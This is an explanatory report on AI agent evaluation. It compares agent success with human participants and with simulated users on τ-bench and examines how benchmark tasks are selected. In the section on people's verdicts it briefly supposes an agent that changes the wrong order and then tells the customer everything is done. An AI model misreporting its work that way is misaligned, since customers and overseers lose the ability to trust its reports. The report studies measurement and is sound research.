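A company can use its own logs to estimate how often its tools change or fail. Estimating how much unfamiliar wording there will be is harder, because the rewordings in the Princeton study are GPT-4o's imitation of hurried typing. Real customers also leave out details, add irrelevant ones and change their minds halfway through, but GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the original information when rewording.

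## Experiments with real people in place of simulated users

Researchers can study how people really talk to an agent by having them play the customer in a test, leaving the agent, tools and grader unchanged. Two teams did this with τ-bench in 2026.

Benchmarks normally use a simulated user because a conversation can't follow a fixed script. The customer's replies depend on what the agent says, and a language model can improvise them for almost nothing. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tried seven models as the customer, at 0.6 to 18 cents per conversation. One of the better models cost 1.75 cents, so running all 375 of their tasks with it costs less than $7. People are much slower. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, and at that pace 375 conversations would take about 60 hours.

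### The same agent with 451 people

The larger experiment is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read a τ-bench instruction, played that customer in a chat with the agent, GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with each of 31 language models as the customer.

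The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models acting as simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, which the researchers attributed to those models' poor instruction-following.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, even for the highest of 31 results. If the conversations are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the gap is nearly five standard errors. The researchers kept only the conversations that GPT-5 judged competent role-play. Without this filter, the gap would probably have been wider, because participants who ignored their instructions would mostly have failed the task.

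### How the simulated customers differed

One participant had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and got an authentication error. Later the agent asked which order it was, and the participant answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the first request in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

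| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or suggest an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also pushed back more bluntly. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the participant repeatedly answered "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and suggested going ahead with the extra bags anyway.

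Some of the other differences depend on the model. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, included 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was about twice as polite as their participants and asked about twice as many questions. But its messages were hardly longer than theirs, so how briefly people write may depend on who takes part and how the researchers instruct them. Both teams measured behaviour mostly by matching words, so the counts in the table don't show, for example, whether a change of approach followed a mistake by the agent.

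### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined such differences into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index (USI). Four of its parts measure behaviour: communication style ($D_1$), how much information the customer gives and when ($D_2$), clarification ($D_3$) and reactions to errors ($D_4$). Each part averages the scores for several features. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

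$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores $100 \times 2 \times 15.3/(49.0+15.3)$, or about 48. The full index is

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+E}{6}$$

where $E$ measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's. ECE stands for expected calibration error, and it measures how far the agent's success rates with the simulator differ from its success rates with people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, 76.0. When the researchers compared the groups of participants with one another, they got 92.7. A stronger model wasn't reliably a better imitator: Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and the older, smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash 74.7.

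To calculate the calibration error, one sorts the tasks into levels of difficulty and takes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\lvert h_i - s_i\rvert$$

where $h_i$ is the success rate with people at level $i$, $s_i$ is the rate with the simulator, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the tasks or conversations. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. On the hard ones the agent succeeds 20% of the time with the simulator and 30% with people, and on the easy ones 80% and 70%. Both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is

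$$0.5\times\lvert 0.30-0.20\rvert + 0.5\times\lvert 0.70-0.80\rvert = 0.10$$

or 10 points.

Because the formula uses absolute differences, chance errors add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfect simulator would score above zero. The participant groups differed from one another by 8.1 points on this measure. The median simulator's error was 12.3 points, so the 77.8% is an extreme case, and a typical simulator does not differ from people much more than the participant groups differ from one another.

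The index is also a poor guide for choosing a simulator to predict success rates. GPT-5.1 has a high index, 73.5, but a calibration error of 17.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an index of only 61.9 and an error of 8.6 points, close to the figure for people.

### Success rates for different groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues first ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models simulating the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Jain and Sandhu found a wider range, from 64.4% to 79.6%, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven models as the customer. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by several points just by choosing another simulator.

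The team selected 18 retail tasks for the experiment with people and recruited about 40 participants for each of nine groups, except one group that had 22. Each participant did four tasks.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
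| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 points, though that comparison includes the smallest group, which had 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant.

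The cause of the difference between the American groups is less clear. The researchers recruited White participants who said they mostly use Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly use African American Vernacular English, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race or any other difference between the groups. They also don't report how much of the dialect appeared in the messages the agent received. The agent may have misunderstood certain wording, or the groups may have approached the role-play differently. Reporting only the 45.2% success rate for all the American participants would have hidden the difference.

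The calibration errors depend partly on the success rates, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated conversations. The agent's average with simulators over the 18 tasks is 50%, since the researchers picked three tasks at each of six success levels from 0% to 100%. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent's lower average accounts for about half of the 20.3-point calibration error. For speakers of Standard American English, the average nearly equals the one with simulators. The 11.7-point error arises because the agent did better with these speakers than with simulators on some tasks and worse on others, as in the worked case.

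### Whether simulators understate success on the hardest tasks

On the three tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones.

The way they chose the hardest tasks weakens the first half of that conclusion. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and put those with no successes in the lowest group. A task that the agent really solves 20% of the time has a chance of

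$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

of failing all five runs, so about a third of such tasks would land in the 0% group. The researchers then compared people's results with those same five runs. The simulated rate in that group is zero by construction, and the rate with people could only be equal or higher.

If tasks' true success rates with simulators were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, those that failed all five runs would have a true average of roughly 14%, and the gap would shrink from 31 points to about 17. The real spread is unknown. GPT-4o solved about 68% of all the retail tasks, so very hard tasks may be rarer than this assumes, which would make the gap smaller still. But the gap would be larger if the simulated user always misread certain instructions that people understand. The claim may be right, but three tasks are weak evidence for it. A fresh set of simulated runs on the same tasks would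 be a fairer test.

The evidence for overstatement on moderate tasks is stronger. At the 60% level, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with American participants. Under the same assumption, its true success rate with simulated users would be about 57%, which is still 18 points higher. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

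### Why agents fail more often with people

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated conversations as an "easy mode", in which the customer volunteers the necessary details, cooperates when the agent makes a mistake and never gets frustrated. Jain and Sandhu found, however, that volunteering details early hardly affects success. It was the most common way their simulators broke the benchmark's instructions, which tell the customer to wait for questions. When it happened, the agent's success rate was 4 points lower on average, though the direction varied between models and business areas. Successful conversations with early disclosure needed about one fewer tool call. When a simulator abandoned or changed the customer's goal, success fell by about 51 points, but this was much rarer.

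Another explanation is that people make mistakes when playing their parts. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault.

| Failed conversations | Agent at fault | User at fault | Both at fault | Another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| With simulated users | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |

If these shares apply to all the failures, the agent alone caused very roughly 13% of the conversations with people to fail, and 24% of those with simulators. This suggests that the agent made fewer mistakes with people, but that people asked for something other than what the instruction specified more often than simulators did.

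How much a participant's mistake matters for a shop depends on the kind of mistake. If a participant forgets that the customer wanted the cheapest lamp, the grader records a failure, but a real customer has no instruction sheet and gets the lamp they asked for. Participants may also give the wrong order number or miss a question, but real customers do that too, and a good agent should notice. The study gives no count of each kind of mistake, so some unknown part of the lower success with people comes from role-play and would not occur in a shop.

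### People's verdicts and the automatic grade

All the success rates so far come from τ-bench's automatic grader. Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations the grader marked as failures as successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Applied to the 495 conversations, these percentages give the following numbers.

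| | Participant judged it successful | Participant judged it unsuccessful or partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed it | 211 | 104 |
| Grader failed it | 127 | 53 |

The grader passed the agent in 64% of conversations and participants reported success in 68%, but their verdicts differed in 231 conversations, or 47%. Participants reported success about as often when the grader had failed the agent as when it had passed the agent. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were also nearly the same in both cases.

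The participants could have been wrong, because they couldn't see the shop's database. An agent that changed the wrong order and then said everything was done would have looked successful to them. Some of the 104 also aren't really disagreements. The survey had an option for tasks that the agent refused because of a policy, with a clear explanation, and the grader passed 81% of the conversations in which participants chose it. In those cases the agent probably did the right thing, but the customer still didn't get a refund. A shop needs to know both whether its records are correct, which the grader measures, and whether the customer is content, which the survey measures.

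A language model can't replace the survey of participants. When GPT-5.1 rated the agent in their place, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did on a three-point scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

### Attempts to correct simulators with instructions

If simulated users are too polite and too forthcoming, an obvious remedy is to prompt them to behave differently. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, using a new prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

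| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt brought the simulator's politeness and early disclosure closer to people's, but the simulator became too uncertain and didn't become more emotional. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with people. The experiment tested only one prompt and one model, so it doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

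Seshadri and colleagues added one instruction to the prompt, to use polite words sparingly. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. They also report that 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, and take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. Chance could explain most of these moves, because even if every task's true success rate were exactly the one first observed, another five runs with the same prompt would move seven or eight of the 18 on average. The team recalculated the levels after the change, so the shifts in calibration error may also be partly due to chance.

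### Simulators trained on human conversations

Other teams have trained models to act as users and checked the results against human data. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real conversations, including some in which people had written down why they sent each message. They also rewarded it for 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements partway through or not answering a question properly. Its calibration error on τ-bench was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 when GPT-5.5 played the customer.

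Phan and colleagues say the agent in that comparison was GPT-5.5 and that it succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. But 63.6% is the rate for GPT-5.2 in the 451-person study, and their other reference figures for people match that study too. If they reused the old human results with a newer agent, some of the difference between simulators and people comes from the better agent, and a simulator that made the agent's job harder would look more accurate than it is.

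*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the same human conversations, kept GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared a plain simulator with several that imitate particular kinds of people. When the simulators were built on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the agent's success rate with the plain simulator differed from its rate with real people by 21 points. PPol, a method that searches for realistic personas, was much harder for a judge to tell from real people, but its gap was 34 points. The paper's own method, CUE, reduced the gap to 12 points. When the simulators were built on GPT-5.4 Mini, CUE was no better than the plain simulator, and both gaps were 9 or 10 points.

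A simulator can thus sound more human but be worse at predicting how an agent will do. This limits the value of tests in which people try to spot the simulator. For *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of programming sessions, four annotators compared pairs of real and simulated users and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated user that writes naturally may still accept broken code.

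Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users to test whether existing measures would detect them. For example, they told the simulated users to approve broken work, gave them a different goal or made them favour one agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the faults, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. The team's new set of measures detected all ten, though the same team chose the faults. The test used sessions in which people build things such as web apps and games with an agent, so the index might do better on the customer-service conversations it was made for. The team also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and the one whose rankings of agents came closest to real users' rankings was not the one that behaved most like real users.

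Better training hasn't closed the gap between simulated and real users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that real users' conversations still score well above those of every simulator tested, including one trained directly on the scoring measures. Combining simulators with different habits may help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), which compares 24 models on coding and writing tasks, finds that such combinations come closer to the range of real users' behavior than each simulator does alone.

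### What paid participants leave out

Like simulated users, the people in these experiments were only playing customers. A participant told to exchange a keyboard keeps going until the exchange is done or the agent refuses, while a real customer can decide that it isn't worth the trouble. All the participants in the larger study lived in the United States, and 89% mainly spoke English.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were free to lose interest. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a model the conversation so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and the simulated message on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

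The simulated messages scored 0.40 higher than the real ones for customers who didn't pay, but only 0.09 higher for those who later paid. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. The simulated non-buyers asked about the price where the real ones said they were busy. Chen also tried telling the model that it could be bored or impatient. The average error fell, but the model then resisted too much when playing customers who went on to buy.

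The title slightly overstates what the data can show. Chen examined only points where there was a real reply for comparison, so the study shows that simulated customers are too interested but doesn't measure how often they would stop answering. The effect may also be smaller in customer service, where people who want a refund have their own reason to persist. Still, the result means that a simulator can match paid participants in every respect and be wrong about customers who are free to leave.

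### Comparing agents with simulators

Simulators could be useful for choosing between agents, because a test that is too easy for all of them can still rank them correctly. Zhou and colleagues defend simulators on these grounds, as a fast and repeatable way to make broad comparisons. Simulators are more repeatable than people, since a developer can test each new version of an agent with the same simulator.

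Neither experiment with people tested this defence, because each used only one agent. The ranking of agents could change with real users if the agents differ in skills that simulated customers rarely require. For example, if one agent is good at asking for missing details and another is good at using the database, a simulator that provides every detail unprompted would hide the first agent's advantage.

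Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. They recommend that this set cover every business area and include both easy and hard tasks. The closer the agents are in performance, the larger the set must be. With success rates around 64%, about 350 conversations with people are enough to measure one agent to within 5 points. Reliably telling apart two agents that differ by 5 points takes about 1,400 conversations with each, or somewhat fewer if both do the same tasks. At ten minutes per conversation, the full 2,800 would take more than 450 hours of people's time.

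## How benchmark tasks are selected and what people ask for

Researchers decided what the participants in those experiments would ask for, though the participants chose their own wording. Benchmark developers pick tasks that they can run and grade, which rules out many ordinary requests. They rarely take a fair sample of what users want.

### What a task needs to enter a benchmark

Most developers look for the same five qualities in a task.

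| The task must be | Because | A request this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | A failure should be the agent's fault | "Get me on tonight's flight", when the flight is full |
| Checkable | The grader needs a definite rule | "Make this letter sound warmer" |
| Repeatable | Every agent should meet the same conditions | "Should I buy the ticket today or wait?" |
| Self-contained | The agent must be able to find everything it needs | "Do it the way Maria did last year" |
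| Clearly worded | The request should have one correct reading | "Sort out my inbox" |

Developers usually make sure that a task is solvable by solving it first. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 tasks for agents that manage customer records, includes a task only if a reference solution can reach the required result from a fresh start. This check catches faulty tasks like those in τ-bench. It still allows requests that an agent should refuse, and the benchmark contains some, but developers have to add them on purpose. Kamiński and colleagues made DynamicMCPBench's tasks from recordings of successful runs, so requests that the recorded agent failed to complete never became tasks.

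Benchmark tasks need answers that can be checked, so they tend to ask for facts rather than judgments. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) covers 104 kinds of scenario taken from cases that users had posted online, and it checks the agent's answers with simple string processing. This method works for a price or a date, but not for judging whether a letter sounds warmer. Benchmarks also need repeatable results, which narrows the choice of tasks further and left MCP-AgentBench mostly with tools that look things up.

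The last two requirements remove much of the uncertainty in real work. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) asks an agent to build a customer-service agent for a simulated client. Its developers made sure that every rule the agent needs is either in a document or known to the client, and that the documents don't contradict one another. They acknowledge that real clients don't guarantee this, and that their test leaves out the part of the job that involves "noticing that the specification has holes."

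Many benchmark developers also remove tasks that are too easy. *DuMateBench* (2026) starts from user sessions on a commercial agent platform with millions of users, and discards those in which the user sent only one message or the agent made little use of tools or files. LiveAgentBench leaves out questions that a simple search can answer. Easy tasks don't help developers tell strong agents apart, but they may be a large part of what people ask for.

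Leaving out vague and impossible requests makes a benchmark easier than real use, while leaving out simple ones makes it harder. A score of 60% could therefore be above or below the success rate users would see.

### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

RealReplicaBench, an unusually well-documented example, comes from Alibaba.com, an online marketplace where businesses buy from suppliers, and is based on conversations with the company's agent. In *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低* (roughly, "agents still have a low success rate in real work"), the Chinese technology blogger 数字生命卡兹克 describes how the team chose the tasks.

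| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Complete conversations | about 1,600,000 |
| Workflows extracted from them | about 200,000 |
| Workflows of high commercial value | about 2,000 |
| Tasks that are repeatable and have a decidable outcome | 107 |

Alibaba.com's president, Zhang (2026), confirms the figures of 1.6 million conversations, 200,000 workflows (called "execution traces") and 107 tasks in *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* Zhang uses the benchmark's newer name, CommerceAgentBench. Only the blogger gives the figure of 2,000.

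There is one task for every 15,000 conversations, but the team may have merged many similar conversations into one workflow, so the ratio doesn't show how many they rejected. A bigger problem than the small number of tasks is that they aren't a random sample of requests. A random sample of 107 would be enough to estimate an agent's success rate to within about 9 percentage points. Adding another thousand tasks chosen in the same way wouldn't make the sample random.

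Choosing tasks by commercial value probably removed many small, frequent requests, such as translating a line from a supplier's message. The last stage would have removed tasks like haggling over a price, which goes differently each time, or choosing the most attractive product photo, which has no agreed answer.

The remaining tasks are not trivial. In one, a purchasing manager returns from a few days away to about 300 emails and has to move a laptop-stand project forward that day. The requirements are scattered over ten emails, and some of them changed over time. The agent has to find the cheapest qualifying supplier out of 20, some of which have confusingly similar names. It also has to flag three suspicious emails that ask for payments to go to a new account, draft a reply, schedule a meeting and write a summary in a fixed format. A program then makes 42 checks in 23 groups, and the agent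 gets no credit unless it passes them all.

The requests come from real conversations, but the agents don't work on the real services. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, describes the benchmark's environments as reproducible replicas of commerce and business services, so the limits of copied websites apply here too.

The blogger reports that Claude Opus 5 did best in an open-source scaffold called Pi, solving 65 of the 107 tasks (60.7%). Only two models solved more than half the tasks in Pi, while six did in Alibaba's own scaffold, which the company designed for this kind of work. Zhang gives a best score of 61.7%, which is one more task.

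### How the mix of tasks moves a score

Even if every task in a benchmark is realistic, the score depends on how many there are of each type. If $s_i$ is the agent's success rate on type $i$ and $w_i$ is that type's share of the tasks, the overall score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks of type A, such as checking an order's status, and 40% of type B, such as settling a dispute over a return. On a benchmark with 80% type A and 20% type B, it scores

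$$0.8\times 90\% + 0.2\times 40\% = 80\%$$

With the shares reversed, it scores

$$0.2\times 90\% + 0.8\times 40\% = 50\%$$

The agent, the tasks and the grading are the same in both cases, but the scores are 30 points apart.

The mix of tasks can also change which agent scores higher. A second agent that solves 75% of each type would score below the first agent on the first benchmark (75% to 80%) and above it on the other (75% to 50%). The two agents tie when type A makes up 70% of the tasks.

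Zhang reports that no model led in all seven categories of work on Alibaba's benchmark. The model that came first on requests for quotes and market research fell behind on settling claims and on checking that product listings met regulations. A seller who mostly handles returns might therefore do better with a model that doesn't rank first overall.

An agent's success rate can vary widely with the type of task. In the first results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, the best agent completed 26.2% of all the assignments but only 8.6% of those in the hardest tier, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). The overall score would therefore be too high an estimate for a company whose work resembles the hardest tier.

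A company that knows its own mix can correct for this by putting its own shares into the formula, as long as the developers publish a score for each type. It can't do that for requests that the benchmark excluded. If a share $f$ of its requests are of excluded kinds, and the agent's success rate on the others is $S$, its overall success rate is somewhere between

$$(1-f)S \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-f)S + f$$

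If $S$ is 60% and $f$ is 30%, that is anywhere from 42% to 72%. More attempts at the existing tasks would make the 60% more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

### Benchmark tasks compared with people's jobs

The most thorough comparison of benchmark tasks with human work is *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026). They collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of the tasks, because many of the larger benchmarks repeat similar ones. A language model matched each sampled task to the job families and skills in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In a check of 90 tasks, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time. The researchers also counted how many people work in each job family.

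The largest group of benchmark tasks by far belonged to computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6% of US employment. Several other job families also involve a lot of work that can be done on a computer but hardly appear in the benchmarks.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
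| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Together, the 43 benchmarks include some work from 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%). GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, includes work from 11 of them, and SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, from three. Benchmarks also concentrate on a few skills. The two most common are getting information and working with computers, which the researchers estimate represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighting each skill by its importance in each job. Benchmarks rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

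Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to developers' preference for work with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. That explanation fits the filters well. Developers can check a repaired program by running its tests, while a manager's decision to delay a product may take a year to judge.

Some of the figures overstate how much agents could do in the neglected fields. The model that classified the work had to label each task as either digital or physical, so it may have counted a staff appraisal or a difficult meeting as digital. The proportions also depend on the researchers' choice of 43 benchmarks, many of which were about software or scientific computing.

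Employment figures don't measure what people ask agents to do. Programmers took up agents early, so a benchmark full of programming tasks could be closer to current use than one that matched the labour market. Researchers would have to compare benchmarks with usage logs to find out, and those logs are mostly private. Comparing benchmarks with jobs is more useful for studying work that agents might take on later, and whether there would be evidence of how well they do it.

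Benchmark writers' own habits are another source of bias. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company, criticises choosing tasks from the research team's browsing history, because such tasks reflect what matters to computer-science academics. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) starts from occupations instead. It takes 2,131 tasks from 287 occupations that involve computers, identifies the skills the occupations share, and designs test tasks for each skill. This gives wider coverage, but researchers still write the requests.

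Benchmarks have also tended to use tasks with too few steps. In 2024, the developers of SEAL, a test suite for models that call APIs, found that existing tool benchmarks consisted mostly of single-step tasks. An agent that gets each call right 95% of the time would complete ten independent calls without an error only about 60% of the time, so a high score on such a benchmark may be a poor predictor of performance on longer jobs. Later benchmarks are more varied. Wang and colleagues found that 27% of their sampled tasks needed only one skill and 33% needed four or more, although a task that needs one skill can still take many steps.

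### Benchmarks built from everyday requests and real jobs

Several benchmarks released in 2026 were designed to reflect more closely what people want from agents. The best published scores on them are well below those on older tests.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | Patterns in more than 10 million user requests | 100 | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
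| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Assignments from working professionals | 122 | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| ClawBench, first version | Everyday jobs on 144 live websites | 153 | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The scores can't be compared with one another because the tasks, scaffolds and graders all differ. The ClawBench result is also for a much older model than the other two results are.

The OpenClaw Foundation, which develops an open-source scaffold, created ShellBench with several partners. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports 53,100 runs with 12 models and five scaffolds. The three best models scored within 1.1 points of one another. The scaffolds' average scores ranged from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for the foundation's own OpenClaw, a difference too small to matter much to a buyer.

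ShellBench tasks combine short requests with untidy workspaces. The median request has 43 words and comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts, chat logs and calendar exports (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). Most tasks contain a complication, such as an outdated record, two accounts with similar names or a phishing message.

The grading is strict. For 90 of the tasks there is a list of criteria, about eight per task on average, and the agent has to meet every required one. If all eight were required and an agent met each of them 94% of the time independently, it would pass only

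$$0.94^8 \approx 0.61$$

or 61% of the tasks. A score of 62.5% can therefore come from an agent that gets most of every task right.

In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group. It picked the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed solely because the agent didn't name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 91% instead of 29%. A group of friends may not need that evidence to decide where to eat, although someone reconciling payments would. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that missing details account for 51% of failures across the benchmark, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found the relevant information.

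ShellBench is also probably harder than a typical day's requests. More than half of its criteria, 381 of 721, concern safety, but most people's requests don't involve threats such as phishing emails. Koc told Rubio-Licht that the team wanted a "good distribution of tasks that gave us good signals" about the models. That is a sensible aim for comparing models, but it differs from matching the frequency of real requests, because a request that every agent can handle doesn't help compare them, however common it is.

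Agents' Last Exam gets its tasks from professionals instead of usage logs. PYMNTS reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 people, who would normally take hours to weeks to finish each one. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results for 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 56 of them, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 53 each, and GPT-6 Astra completed 52. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon's average score was 77.4%. The best result has risen from 26.2% to 45.9% since the first release, but the set of tasks has also changed, so newer models may not account for all of the increase.

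The need for a definite answer still affects which work gets in. Only two of the 122 tasks are legal ones, and in one of those the agent calculates fees from a billing register. Law firms do this work, but a client would be unlikely to choose a lawyer for it. The physical and life sciences, which employ relatively few people, supply 26 tasks. An even spread across industries helps show where agents are weak, but the average score isn't a reliable forecast of how an agent would do at a particular company.

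ClawBench tests agents on live websites with tasks such as booking a flight, applying for a job or ordering food. It is harder to pass than many older web tests because it checks the details that the agent submits. The grader first checks whether the agent's final request went to the correct web address, and a language model then judges the contents. In an example from TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, an agent that enters the wrong delivery address on Uber Eats fails even if its request goes to the correct web address.

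The second check lowers scores a lot. In one published run on a newer set of 130 tasks, the agent sent the right kind of request in 63 tasks but passed only 24. A test that checked only for the right endpoint would have given it 48% instead of 18%.

Steel.dev lists GPT-5.4 at 6.5% on the first set of tasks, while OpenAI had reported 92.8% for the same model on Online-Mind2Web. Both tests aim to measure how well an agent handles ordinary tasks on live websites. The scaffold, blocked sites or the stricter grading may explain part of the gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of task selection alone. But a buyer who knew only one of the two figures would have a very misleading idea of what GPT-5.4 could do on the web.

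### Requests that leave something out

People often leave out information in their requests that an agent needs. *ICAE-Bench and the Information-to-Execution Gap* (2026) contrasts the usual programming benchmark, which gives the agent a precise description of a fault or a set of failing tests, with a request like "build me a dashboard that shows deployment status". Given that request, the agent has to decide what the dashboard should contain or ask the user.

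In many benchmarks, nobody is there to answer an agent's clarifying questions. If a request has two equally likely readings, an agent that picks one and carries it out correctly will pass half the time, while an agent that stops to ask will always fail. Developers who tune their agents on such tests therefore have a reason to make the agents guess.

Tests with a simulated user can reward agents for asking questions. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes 662 shopping tasks in which some of the customer's requirements are implied by the request, some are in a stored profile, and the agent can learn the rest only by asking the right questions. τ-bench has no penalty for unnecessary questions, so an agent could ask about every detail and still get full marks, though a real customer might well give up.

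The best choice in real use depends on what a mistake would cost. If an agent guesses correctly with probability $p$, a wrong guess costs the user $L$ minutes and answering a question costs $q$ minutes, then asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)L > q$$

Suppose the agent is 80% sure of what the user wants, and a question takes one minute to answer. If a wrong flight booking would take an hour to fix, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If a wrong chart colour would take two minutes to change, guessing wastes 24 seconds on average, so the agent should pick one without asking. Pass-or-fail grading doesn't measure any of this time.

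CRM-Agent-Bench shows that developers can include ambiguous requests and still grade them by the final state of the records. But the developers have to decide in advance what the customer wanted, and a real user may not have decided yet. The test also can't include all the small corrections users make during a task. The blogger points out that people and agents often do a task together, so the completion rate in everyday work should be higher than on a fully automatic test like RealReplicaBench.

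### Whether clean tasks measure an upper limit

One defence of selected tasks is that they measure what an agent can do under good conditions. An agent that can't find the cheapest supplier when all the information is available is unlikely to manage when half of it is missing. τ^τ-Bench deliberately gives up some realism because its results couldn't have been graded without known facts and consistent documents. A clean task also makes failures easier to explain, since the tester can rule out a missing file or a contradictory instruction.

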